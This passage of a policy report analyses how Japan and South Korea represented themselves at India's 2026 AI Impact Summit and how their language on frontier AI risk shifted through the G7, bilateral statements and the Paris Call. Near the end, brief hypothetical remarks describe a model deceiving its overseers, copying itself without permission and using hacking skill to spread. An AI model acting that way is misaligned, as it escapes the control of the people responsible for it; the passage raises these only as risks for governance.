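Some people who work on AI's harms also liked the change. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, told Perrigo that the summit had made it credible to talk about happiness, welfare and flourishing. CPPR gave the practical example of a country such as Nigeria or Tanzania using shared benchmarks to check whether an AI system its government planned to buy was fair. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* described such tools as necessary but too narrow without legal and institutional reform.

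Brookings took a middle view. It described the summit as more of a trade show than a policy conference, but argued that safety was still addressed there as a practical problem of testing and standards. That reasonably describes the Trusted AI Commons and many side events, but not the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

The organisers were right that most countries need access to AI more urgently than a definition of intolerable risk, but the declaration does little to provide either. Nolan reports that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and the declaration doesn't commit either of them to share any of it. Countries without frontier models are also exposed to those models' dangers. A pathogen engineered with a model's help would cross borders, and a country with few doctors would be among the least able to cope.

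Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubted that other governments could have achieved much, because frontier AI comes almost entirely from the United States and, to a lesser degree, China. By his reasoning, Japan and South Korea had little leverage over the leading companies' behavior. They could still have asked for a sentence on severe risks, though the United States might then have refused to sign.

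A declaration could have served both aims. Before the summit, Aguirre and Tegmark (2026), who lead the Future of Life Institute, asked India to set up joint mechanisms for the Global South to help evaluate extreme-risk AI capabilities. They also wanted developing countries to join international work on biosecurity and loss of control. The Trusted AI Commons provides some of the shared tools this would require, but the declaration gives it no mandate to look for those dangers.

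## Whom Japan and South Korea sent to New Delhi and what they said there

Japan's prime minister and South Korea's president did not attend the leaders' part of the New Delhi summit on 19 and 20 February 2026, although Emmanuel Macron of France, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and Guy Parmelin of Switzerland did. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae of Japan sent a video message and one of her special advisors, Uno Yoshimasa. South Korea sent its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon. What these people said and whom they met is better evidence of what their governments wanted than the New Delhi declaration, which almost any government could accept.

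### The election and Takaichi's absence

Japan held a general election on 8 February, and Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party won by a landslide. The Diet convened on 18 February and re-elected her as prime minister, according to Viet Nam News' *Takaichi reelected as Japan PM at Diet after LDP's huge election win* (2026). The leaders' session in New Delhi was on 19 February, the day before she was due to set out her government's programme to the Diet in *Policy Speech by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae to the 221st Session* (2026).

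The schedule explains Takaichi's absence well, because a return flight to India would have used up much of the time between the vote and the speech. It probably also kept cabinet ministers at home, since they normally attend policy speeches. Takaichi was partly responsible for the scheduling conflict, because the prime minister decides when to call an early election and the lower house had more than two years of its term left. But no Japanese leader would plan an election around an AI summit, and her absence does not indicate indifference to AI.

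Ishiba does not appear to have sent a message to the Paris summit. Takaichi sent a recorded one to New Delhi in the week she returned to office. Recording a message takes a prime minister little time, but it returned Japan to its practice at Bletchley and Seoul, where Kishida had taken part remotely and someone more junior had attended in person.

Japan sent Uno to New Delhi. He had a closer connection to the prime minister than Matsumoto, the parliamentary vice-minister who went to Paris, but he was not a minister. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded that he attended in person but did not report anything he said.

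The Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI also went to both summits. In Paris it held a session on AI agents and how people could keep control of them. Its secretary general, Harayama Yuko, went to New Delhi with three colleagues, two faculty supervisors and a master's student. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) begins with an official side event on young people and AI, held on 16 February.

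### Takaichi's message from beginning to end

*AI Impact Summit, Video Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan* (2026) has fewer than 500 words in English. A Tokyo database of diplomatic documents holds a copy with the original headings. Between the introduction and the conclusion, the message has a single section, on working together to create an ecosystem of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI."

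Takaichi began with the summit's aim of using AI for inclusive growth and the protection of the planet in a way that benefits all of humanity. In the English version, Japan "fully supports this vision". The Japanese text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is slightly less emphatic, because its verb, *sandō suru*, means to agree or approve, and nothing in the sentence corresponds to "fully". In both versions, she accepted the adoption and inclusion agenda before mentioning any risk.

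She then said that a safe, secure and trustworthy ecosystem was essential for promoting innovation and turning it into economic and social development. This makes safety a condition of adoption, presumably because people and companies will use AI more if they can rely on it. The Seoul ministers had treated severe harm as a problem whether or not it slowed adoption.

Her next sentence was the only one about risk. She wanted countries to share an interoperable ecosystem, in which their different rules and tools work together, while minimising the risks of AI. The only risk she named was to information security. The Japanese phrase she used, *jōhō sekyuriti o hajime* ("starting with information security"), implies a longer list, but listeners could not tell whether it included weapons or loss of control.

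Information security overlaps with frontier safety when a powerful model helps someone break into a network, but the phrase more readily suggests leaks and stolen data. Takaichi was the third Japanese prime minister in a row, after Kishida and Ishiba, to mention a danger to information but not weapons or loss of control.

She said that "trustworthiness" was the key to minimising the risks. She presented the Hiroshima AI Process as a product of this principle and said that 60 countries and regions now supported it through the Friends Group, five more than a year earlier. She said a leading Indian AI company, which she did not name, had just joined the process's partner companies. She also announced that the Friends Group would meet at ministerial level in Tokyo the following month. Most of the visitors to its first meeting had been directors-general, so Japan was raising the rank of its own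 forum.

The Japanese news agency Jiji Press put this announcement in its headline, *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*, and described the meeting as one on the use of AI, although the Hiroshima process exists to set rules for developers.

Takaichi turned next to the Global South. She said Japan was creating AI ecosystems with India, Africa, Central Asia and the members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, and adapting them to local conditions. She listed five kinds of work:

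- trustworthy AI that reflects each country's languages and cultures
- training for AI specialists
- joint research
- AI solutions to each country's social problems
- "ensuring the safety of AI"

Safety appears as a separate task only here in the message, last in the list. She did not say what the work consisted of or how much Japan would spend on it.

Takaichi concluded by calling AI the pillar of her growth strategy and promising to promote public and private investment in trustworthy AI. In the economic part of her policy speech to the Diet the next day, she listed AI with semiconductors and shipbuilding among investments for growth. She put cyber security in a separate group of investments, for resilience against crises, along with food, energy and health care. She promised to begin publishing investment roadmaps for advanced technologies in March and to publish a full growth strategy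 in the summer.

She ended her message to the summit by saying that Japan intended to host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity" and asking other countries for their support. Hosting would require more money and political effort from Japan than anything else in the message, and the offer suggests more interest in the series than Japan had shown in Paris. But she gave no theme for a Japanese summit. Hosts have a good deal of influence over the subject, as Yoon showed when he added innovation and inclusiveness in Seoul, so the offer is not a commitment to frontier safety unless Japan puts it on the programme.

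In the version from the prime minister's office, *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit* (2026), Takaichi used "trustworthy" or "trustworthiness" eight times, "safe" twice, and "safety" and "risks" once each. She did not mention frontier AI, risk thresholds or the testing of models. She was still more explicit about safety and risk than the declaration her government endorsed, which mentions neither.

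In its summary of Takaichi's remarks, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs kept the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" but left out the sentence on risks and the item on ensuring safety. It also wrote that Japan would expand the Friends Group, which Takaichi had implied rather than promised. The ministry evidently thought the group's growth mattered more than the risks.

### South Korea's delegation

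Bae, whom the organisers of the Paris summit had invited as a company executive, went to New Delhi as South Korea's science minister. Yoo had been science minister at the time of the Paris summit, but the post now also carried the title of deputy prime minister.

South Korea was therefore formally represented at a slightly higher level than in Paris, but the comparison makes its representation look better than it was, because the country had only an acting president during the Paris summit. By February 2026 it had an elected president again, Lee Jae-myung, who had been in office for eight months. The summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, also an important holiday in Korea, which may have made a presidential visit awkward. South Korea kept its delegation at the level of the ministry responsible for AI, while other countries sent presidents.

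The ministry announced the trip on 13 February. According to The Korea Times (2026), Bae said the summit would help South Korea build on the Seoul summit, become more than a technology powerhouse and take a lead in global AI governance. He also wanted to extend what he called AI diplomacy to the Global South.

The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghun Attends India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a preview of the trip, gave each summit a theme: safety for the United Kingdom, innovation and inclusion for South Korea, action for France and impact for India. Safety was listed only for the United Kingdom, although it had also been the first of Yoon's three values in Seoul. The newspaper may only have meant to show what each host had added to the series.

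### Bae's speech and his meeting with Anthropic

Bae spoke on 19 February at the session for heads of delegation. No full text appears to be public, so this paragraph relies on Korean news reports of the ministry's account. He stressed a vision of AI that serves the common prosperity of humanity, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghun Holds Bilateral Meeting with Anthropic CEO* (2026). DigitalToday (2026), a Korean technology news site, reported that he also described South Korea's digital infrastructure, its transition to AI and its experience with the AI Basic Act.

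That experience was only four weeks old. The act had turned part of the Seoul commitments into law, but none of the accounts reports that Bae told the summit this. *Science minister shares S. Korea's AI vision at India Impact Summit* (2026), a report by the news agency Yonhap that the Indian agency IANS carried, described the act as a framework against misinformation and other hazards.

Before the trip, the ministry had also promised examples from health care, manufacturing and education. These suited an audience of governments that wanted to know how to use AI, much as Yoo's remarks on electricity had suited a Paris session on sustainability. Bae appears not to have mentioned dangerous capabilities, but a short ministry summary could easily have left out a sentence about them. Takaichi's silence on the subject is stronger evidence because the full text of Takaichi's remarks is available.

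Bae also met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They discussed cooperation on AI safety and the likely effect on industry of Claude Cowork, an AI agent that Anthropic had released the month before. The ministries' accounts mention no other conversation about safety between either delegation and a frontier developer in New Delhi. The Asia Business Daily reported no such conversation in Paris, where Yoo's meetings were with other governments.

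Yonhap mentioned only cooperation in the AI industry, so it is unclear how much of the meeting was about safety. But the meeting may have helped bring about the agreement on AI safety and security that South Korea's science ministry and Anthropic later signed, and such an agreement matters more for frontier safety than a paragraph in a speech.

### The Global Partnership on AI council

On 20 February Bae co-chaired a ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), his most prominent role of the week. South Korea and Singapore are the partnership's co-chairs for 2026. A group of countries centred on the G7 launched GPAI and merged it with the OECD's work on AI in 2024. It has 44 member countries and promotes AI in line with the OECD's principles, with advice from experts at centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo. Its council meets at ministerial level to direct its programme of work,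 according to the OECD's page *GPAI Declarations*. The partnership produces research, tools and policy advice but does not regulate.

Bae called for "responsible use" of AI, and for concrete results as well as talk about what AI might do, according to IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026). "Responsible use" was the closest he reportedly came to addressing safety that day. The phrase concerns the people who use AI systems, whereas the Seoul commitments were about what developers must do before anyone uses them.

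The reports differ on what Bae offered other countries. IANS wrote that South Korea aimed to share "such assets", meaning its infrastructure and talent, with the global community. According to DigitalToday (2026), he described his country's efforts on computing infrastructure, data, talent and practical trials, and said he would share them. The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Chairs GPAI Ministerial Council Meeting in India* (2026) reports only that he presented these efforts. Sharing computing power would be a much larger commitment than sharing experience. Bae more likely meant experience, because South Korea's science ministry had complained a year earlier that the country was badly short of computing power.

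Bae and his co-chair, Singapore's digital minister Josephine Teo, issued a summary, *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). The ministers named six priorities for the partnership:

- better evidence on AI policies, computing capacity and investment
- a wider and easier reporting framework for the Hiroshima process's code of conduct
- further analysis of new developments, including agentic AI
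- more tools for trustworthy AI, some of them for the Trusted AI Commons
- a policy toolkit for countries inside and outside the partnership
- studies of AI's effects on agriculture and other sectors

The second priority supports Japan's most important project on AI safety, so a Korean minister was endorsing Japanese policy. The fourth connects South Korea with the Trusted AI Commons, though presiding over a council that contributes tools does not amount to endorsing it. Work on agents could address loss of control, productivity or privacy, and the co-chairs did not specify which. They did not mention weapons, thresholds or frontier AI.

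Singapore took part in the adoption and inclusion agenda, co-chairing the summit's working group on science, and its minister, Josephine Teo, also brought a plan on safety. Singapore planned to use the summit to announce a second International Scientific Exchange for AI Safety later in 2026, focused on the risks of AI agents, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from her ministry. The first exchange, in 2025, brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries and produced a list of research priorities. South Korea announced no comparable safety initiative.

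### Bae's talks with Singapore, India and the United States

Bae met Teo, India's technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw and Michael Kratsios, who headed the American delegation and directs the White House science office. He and Teo discussed how to work together as co-chairs. He and Vaishnaw shared their experience of hosting an AI summit and chairing the GPAI, and discussed possible cooperation on international standards and norms for AI. The standards could include ones for testing frontier models, but the ministry's account, as DigitalToday reported it, does not specify what they would cover.

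The meeting with Kratsios covered AI policy in the two countries and the Technology Prosperity Deal, which South Korea and the United States had concluded in October 2025 around an Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Gyeongju. Yoo had also met a White House official in Paris, one less senior than Kratsios, to review scientific cooperation, but the New Delhi agenda was more specific.

On the same day, Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, an area in which Bae had come to New Delhi hoping to lead. No report mentions a disagreement, and there may not have been one, because by governance Bae seems to have meant standards, evidence and voluntary cooperation. A Korean proposal for binding limits on frontier models would have been much harder to discuss in the same meeting as a technology deal.

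Bae's interest in the Global South was also government policy. South Korea's national AI strategy committee and science ministry issued *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (Korea AI Action Plan, 2026) that month. Its main goal is to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. One of its three pillars is contributing to a "global AI basic society", in which everyone has access to the benefits of AI. The plan has 12 strategic fields, including computing infrastructure, AI models, regulatory reform, culture and defence. None has "safety" in its title, although some may include safety work.

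### The first Japanese–Korean meeting on AI

Officials from the two foreign ministries held their first meeting on AI in Tokyo on 5 February, eleven days before the summit week began. It was a working-level meeting between two division heads, Shin Dong-min for South Korea and Kadomoto Akira for Japan. Only South Korea appears to have published an account, *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries’ AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026).

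The meeting grew out of a joint science and technology committee that had met in November 2025 for the first time in 15 years, according to MLex's *South Korea, Japan resume science-technology meeting to discuss AI, quantum* (2025). The two officials discussed national AI policies, cooperation on global governance and practical projects, including physical AI (AI in robots and other machines). They agreed to meet regularly.

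On global governance, the Korean ministry listed the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the Hiroshima process and APEC (the Asia-Pacific economic forum), but not the AI summits. The list only gives examples, so the officials may well have talked about New Delhi, but the ministry did not think it worth mentioning even though the summit was less than two weeks away. There is also no sign of a joint position on the summit declaration. Negotiators settled its text within days of this meeting, which would have been a late but convenient moment for the two governments to ask together for a sentence on severe risks.

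### The two governments compared

Takaichi spoke with more authority than Bae, but Bae attended in person. He gave a speech, chaired a council, and met with representatives of three governments and a frontier AI developer. Uno left almost no public record. As in Paris, South Korea made more use of the summit than Japan did. Japan again put more of its effort into the Hiroshima process, though this time Takaichi used the summit to promote it.

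Japan's participation changed more than South Korea's between the two summits. In Paris, a junior politician represented Japan, and any remarks he made were not recorded. A year later, its prime minister endorsed the summit's aim, described Japan's own programme and asked to host a future summit. She also spoke briefly about risk.

South Korea presented less safety work in New Delhi than its earlier statements had suggested. A year after Yoo announced a bid to lead the institute network, South Korea's ministers had turned instead to the GPAI, which works mainly on policy and adoption. The Korean institute had just published a joint test with Singapore of data leaks by AI agents. This would have been a good example of practical safety work, but Bae's ministry did not mention it in its accounts of his speech or his meeting with Teo.

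Of the two countries, only South Korea had a law that placed duties on developers of the largest models. In the available record, though, its delegate said less about risk in public than Japan's did.

### Does "trustworthy AI" include frontier safety?

Takaichi's favourite phrase could be a more diplomatic name for frontier safety. The best argument for this is that the Hiroshima process has a code of conduct covering dangers such as help with biological weapons. A government that joins the Friends Group because it likes the idea of trustworthy AI therefore also supports work on these dangers, even if it has no interest in weapons or thresholds. A vaguer phrase may also have been useful with an American administration that disliked talk of safety. The institute network had dropped "safety" from its name two months earlier.

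But Takaichi did use the words "safe" and "safety" in her remarks to the summit. She listed ensuring the safety of AI separately from developing trustworthy AI, which suggests that she meant different things by the two.

Later Japanese practice also supports this. A summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs shows that in July 2026, Japan and India named frontier AI directly when they addressed its misuse for cyberattacks. They used "safe, secure and trustworthy" in a different part of the text, on infrastructure and supply chains.

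The Japanese word for trustworthiness, *shinraisei*, adds to the difficulty because it also means reliability in the engineering sense. A hospital wants a reliable AI system, but so does a criminal who uses one for hacking. Accuracy, privacy and fairness mostly protect the people who use a system or are judged by it. The victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may never have used the system, so their safety does not depend on whether its users can trust it.

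Loss of control fits the word "trustworthiness" better, because a model that deceives its overseers or copies itself without permission is plainly untrustworthy. Japan could have used the word to raise this danger at New Delhi without borrowing the Bletchley summit's vocabulary, but Takaichi did not.

What she meant by the phrase also changed as she went on. It first meant the key to minimising risk, then the principle that 60 governments support, then AI that reflects local languages and cultures, and finally something for Japanese companies and the state to invest in. Trustworthiness is a sensible selling point for a country whose companies do not build the most capable models. But an audience cannot tell from a phrase used this broadly which dangers a government has in mind.

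In New Delhi, Japan replaced talk of frontier safety with talk of "trustworthy AI", though some of the substance of frontier safety remained in the Hiroshima code. How much remains in practice depends on what companies report about severe risks. Bae, Teo and their fellow ministers wanted the reporting framework to have more participants and a wider scope, but they did not say which risks it should cover.

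## What the two governments said about frontier AI after New Delhi

On 9 November 2026, Takaichi told an online meeting on AI security, hosted by France, that the most advanced AI brought new dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. She had not mentioned loss of control in New Delhi. Japan's language changed in stages between March and November. South Korea's public statements over the same months dealt mostly with industry and the spread of AI, though fewer are available to compare.

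### The second Friends Group meeting

Takaichi had promised in New Delhi that ministers would attend the next Friends Group meeting. Nine countries, including Japan but not South Korea, sent someone at ministerial level to Tokyo on 15 and 16 March, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). The visitors were more senior than a year earlier, but only 34 of the group's 66 countries and regions took part, compared with about 40 of 55.

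A state minister, Horiuchi Noriko, read out a message from Takaichi. Much of it repeated what Takaichi had told the New Delhi summit a month before. In *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, Takaichi (2026) again named information security as the only specific risk and again put "ensuring the safety of AI" last in a list of Japan's projects. She added that in 2016, as communications minister, she had proposed that the G7 discuss principles for AI development.

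The meeting produced an action plan of voluntary projects for the coming year (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Half of the plan is about governance, mainly seminars, workshops on the reporting framework and a study of how the Hiroshima process fits with other rules. The other half is about putting AI to use, and includes courses that the World Bank and Japan's communications ministry run for officials from member countries.

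The word "frontier" appears once in the plan, in an entry from the non-profit SaferAI, which intended to hold a workshop on modelling "large-scale risks to society from frontier AI". The subject was useful because the institute network had just left open whether evaluations should use risk models at all. Anthropic's entry also bears on severe risks, since the company uses the Hiroshima framework to report on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. No government ministry offered a project on weapons, loss of control or thresholds.

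The only Korean entry came from Fayston Preparatory School, which planned to compare the reporting framework with how schools govern themselves. Members outside the G7 could lead projects, as government bodies from Singapore, Thailand and Egypt did. But most members led none, so the South Korean government's absence from the list of volunteers is only slight evidence of its priorities.

### Japan's statement with France

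Takaichi and Macron issued a joint statement on AI when they met on 1 April, according to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The statement's first section is on AI safety. In the ministry's Japanese text, the two leaders stressed the need to address security and safety risks from AI models and systems "with high systemic impact". The phrase would cover frontier models without naming them. The examples that follow are information manipulation and cybersecurity.

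The leaders also wanted the Japanese and French safety institutes to do more joint research on safety, security and evaluation. This is more concrete than anything Takaichi said in New Delhi, because it assigns work to two existing bodies. The statement gives no budget, timetable or specific topic for the research.

The leaders also reaffirmed their commitment to inclusive and sustainable AI, in line with the 2025 Paris statement. They welcomed an agreement between Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, and Current AI, the public-interest platform founded in Paris without Japan's help. They set up a regular dialogue between senior officials.

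Japan and France held their first high-level dialogue on AI in Paris on 19 June. Officials concentrated on national AI capabilities, cooperation with the Global South, and the use of AI in security and dual-use technologies. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026) mentions safety only in the familiar phrase about "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" ecosystems, and does not mention joint research by the institutes. The institutes may have been working on such research separately, but the officials in charge of the partnership evidently had other priorities.

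### Frontier AI at the G7 summit

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and convened the group's digital ministers in Paris on 29 May. The Japanese Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026) lists "Promoting Secure AI" first among four priorities, ahead of adoption, the resilience of the digital sector and the protection of minors. The agency's vice-minister, Tomiyasu, talked about guidelines for the Japanese government's own use of generative AI and about the free flow of data. Both are sensible subjects for an agency that runs government computer systems, but they have little to do with frontier safety.

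Takaichi went further at a working lunch during the G7 leaders' summit in Evian on 17 June, saying it was important to address "the serious risks posed by frontier AI" as well as its opportunities. She also called for better protection of finance, telecommunications and electricity against cyberattacks, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). The chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the guests.

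The ministry's account mentions infrastructure but does not otherwise specify the serious risks. Takaichi spent at least as much time on growth, and promised investment in AI for particular industries and for robots.

### The statement with India and the UN dialogue

Two weeks later, on 2 July, Takaichi and Modi gave the fullest account of the problem that Japan had yet endorsed. They recognised that frontier models have advanced cyber capabilities, which can help defenders as well as attackers. The *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also discusses "evaluation, controlled release and trusted access". Under such an arrangement, a developer tests a powerful model and at first gives it only to selected users, who can then find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers obtain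 a similar model.

The two leaders wanted these decisions to take account of the "legitimate cyber-defense needs of responsible partners". In other words, if American companies restricted their strongest models, Japan and India wanted to be among those with access. This was reasonable, since both countries have large banks and power grids to defend, but they were asking for more use of frontier AI by the right people. In their statement, they also encouraged cooperation on evaluating models and their capabilities, partly through the Trusted AI Commons.

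Four days later, the United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Paris statement had reaffirmed plans for this meeting. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying that the meeting gave every country a seat at the table for the first time. Japan sent Onishi Yohei, a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, who held the same rank as Matsumoto had in Paris.

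Onishi, in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, used much of the same material as Takaichi's New Delhi message: the Hiroshima process, AI that reflects local languages and cultures, and Japan's wish to host a summit. On risk, Takaichi had referred only to information security, whereas Onishi named false information, infringements of privacy and intellectual property, and threats to cybersecurity. Onishi added that "highly capable frontier AI" was making matters more complex and serious.

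Onishi's wording leaves unclear whether frontier AI was worsening every risk he listed or only the threats to cybersecurity. The Japanese foreign ministry's summary of the speech, in *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026), supports the narrower reading because it refers to "security risks" that frontier AI is making worse. Onishi did not mention weapons or loss of control. Outside the main session, he discussed the risks of frontier AI and the plan for a Japanese summit with representatives of other governments, including those of Britain, Canada and the Netherlands.

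### Why Japan's wording changed

The table compares what Japanese leaders and officials said about risk during the year. It leaves out child protection, which they also raised several times.

| Month in 2026 | Speaker or text | Risks named | Frontier AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Takaichi's message to New Delhi | Information security | No |
| March | Takaichi's message to the Friends Group | Information security | No |
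| April | Statement with France | Information manipulation, cybersecurity | No |
| June | Takaichi at the G7 summit | "Serious risks" of frontier AI; attacks on infrastructure | Yes |
| July | Statement with India | Misuse of cyber capabilities | Yes |
| July | Onishi at the UN | Misinformation, privacy, intellectual property, cybersecurity | Yes |
| November | Takaichi at the French meeting | Cyberattacks, loss of control | Yes |

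The change between April and July most likely happened because frontier models had become much better at hacking. The statement with India and Onishi's speech both directly link frontier AI to cyber capabilities. The statement's passage on controlled release would also have little purpose unless the two governments expected developers to hold some models back. This evidence is circumstantial, since none of these texts names a model or an incident.

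French influence may also help explain why Japan first raised frontier risks, but not why it continued to do so elsewhere. France had put secure AI at the top of the G7's digital agenda, and Takaichi first spoke of frontier risks at a French summit, where she may have adopted the host's vocabulary. But France had no part in the statement with India, which has the most specific language on cyber capabilities, and Onishi spoke at a UN meeting with a much broader agenda.

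### South Korea at the G7 and in San Francisco

South Korea attended the G7 digital ministers' meeting of 29 May as an invited country for the second year running. Ryu Je-myeong, the second vice-minister at the science ministry, led its delegation. He told the session for invited countries that they should not have to choose between innovation and trust, Digital Today reported.

Most of the policies Ryu described would help spread AI: vouchers for small firms that adopt it, training for specialists, and support based on data centres. He also cited the AI Basic Act, the safety institute and the Seoul summit to the G7 as examples of balancing safety and innovation. Bae's ministry had largely left South Korea's safety work out of its accounts of New Delhi. The newspaper's report, based on a ministry announcement, does not mention frontier AI, cyberattacks or weapons.

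On the same trip, Ryu planned to meet Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, to discuss industrial cooperation and how the AI Basic Act should develop. Asking a developer how a law works in practice is sensible, but whether it helps safety depends on whether the government is trying to make the duties clearer or lighter. The ministry did not indicate which.

President Lee Jae-myung set out a broader vision on 24 July, in a speech he called the San Francisco Declaration on AI. *Lee's San Francisco declaration casts Korea as hub* (Ji, 2026) describes a South Korea that would build and supply AI, adopt it quickly and take it into new markets. Lee wanted responsible, human-centred development to turn AI's gains into opportunity for everyone. The declaration was close to the adoption and inclusion agenda, with South Korea as a supplier.

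These two occasions are a narrow basis for judging South Korea's view of frontier AI. Both were opportunities to promote the country's industry, and a government can work on dangerous capabilities without mentioning them in speeches. South Korea's safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026. But a foreign partner relying only on the speeches would have learned much more about Korean chips and data centres than about Korean concern over severe risks.

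### The G7 returns to loss of control and weapons

The G7 digital ministers met again on 20 October, this time online, and discussed frontier AI in terms much closer to those of the Seoul ministers. The French chair's statement divides the risks into two groups. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second is deliberate misuse, for cyberattacks or for developing chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) gives a detailed account that draws on the Japanese government's translation.

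The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before releasing a model. They also considered a special high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI, but made no decision. Existing G7 groups divide the subject among digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs officials, who might respond separately to the same emergency without such a group.

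Japan's communications minister, Fujii, said that the Hiroshima process had to respond quickly to new risks. He offered cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing, and said Japan would use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values. The process had grown by then, with reports from 31 organisations on the OECD's website in early October under the revised reporting framework, up from 19 in the first round in April 2025. Seven were Japanese in both rounds, so the increase came from abroad. More reports make it easier to compare companies, but the number doesn't show how much the companies disclose about weapons or loss of control.

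South Korea joined the October meeting only for a second item, on protecting minors online, along with Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya. Only G7 members and the OECD took part in the discussion of frontier AI, so South Korea had no opportunity to speak in it. Japan said more about frontier AI in 2026 in good part because its G7 membership gave it repeated occasions to do so.

### Takaichi and the Paris Call

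The French-hosted meeting on 9 November, where Takaichi mentioned loss of control, produced a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to a Jiji Press report, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she said that the effects of such risks crossed borders and that countries had to discuss how to promote innovation while dealing with risks. The report is a summary, so she may also have mentioned weapons.

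The declaration covers far more of the Seoul agenda than either the Paris statement of 2025 or the New Delhi declaration. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the Dutch government, names misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. It also cites both the Hiroshima process and the Seoul company commitments as foundations for the work. Its main promises are:

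- a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks
- publication of evaluation results that are not sensitive
- developers' mechanisms for shutting down a model, including during training and internal use
- faster sharing of information about serious incidents, and protected channels for whistleblowers

The Paris Call still sets no common limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), and the French group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. Governments had thus returned to the dangers that ministers named in Seoul, but not to the thresholds they had planned to define before the first Paris summit.

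It is unclear whether Japan signed the joint declaration. The Dutch government lists Japan among nine signatories, with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six, without Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom. Stanciuc also counted six on the evening of 10 November. The next day, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Prime Minister Takaichi had called for more AI safety but had not signed.

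Only the Dutch source indicates that Japan signed. The Canadian and press sources indicate that it didn't, but the journalists may have relied on the same early list as the Canadians. Canada noted that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that the list was being updated. The Dutch text and the organiser's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), both include verification among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian copy doesn't. This suggests that the Dutch worked from a later text, and perhaps from a later list. However, they could have mistaken some participants for signatories.

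Whether Japan signed matters because the declaration goes further than Japanese law. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. Japan's AI Promotion Act has no penalties and no special duties for frontier developers. If Japan signed, it accepted a principle that its law does not yet implement. If it didn't, that gap is one possible reason, and another is that the United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

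South Korea is on none of the lists. Its AI Basic Act already requires the largest developers to assess and reduce risks, so South Korea could have reconciled the declaration with its law more easily than Japan could. Its absence does not prove that it refused, particularly from a list that was still open.

The companies' signatures reversed the pattern in Seoul, where Naver and Samsung Electronics had signed and no Japanese company had. The Canadian list includes Sakana AI and no Korean company, but the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, so whether it signed is also uncertain.

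### Do cyberattacks count as frontier safety?

Cyberattacks were a special concern at Bletchley, but the Seoul ministers did not include them among the severe risks they defined. Japan's June and July statements were therefore closer to Bletchley than to Seoul, though they covered only part of what was addressed at Bletchley.

There are still good reasons to count this concern as frontier safety. A model that can break into a bank's network is dangerous because of its general ability, and governments have to measure that ability before release if they want to limit the damage. The statement with India supports such testing. A developer that restricts a model because it is too good at hacking is also doing for one risk roughly what the Seoul companies promised to do for all severe risks. Hacking skill is also relevant to loss of control, since a model that can break into other computers has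 more places to copy itself.

The remedies differ, however. Trusted access works against hackers because defenders can use the same model to repair their systems first. It helps much less against a pathogen, because a health ministry cannot fix people's vulnerability to disease the way a bank fixes its software. It may not help at all against loss of control, because a model that deceives the people who run it could also deceive a friendly government that is given access.

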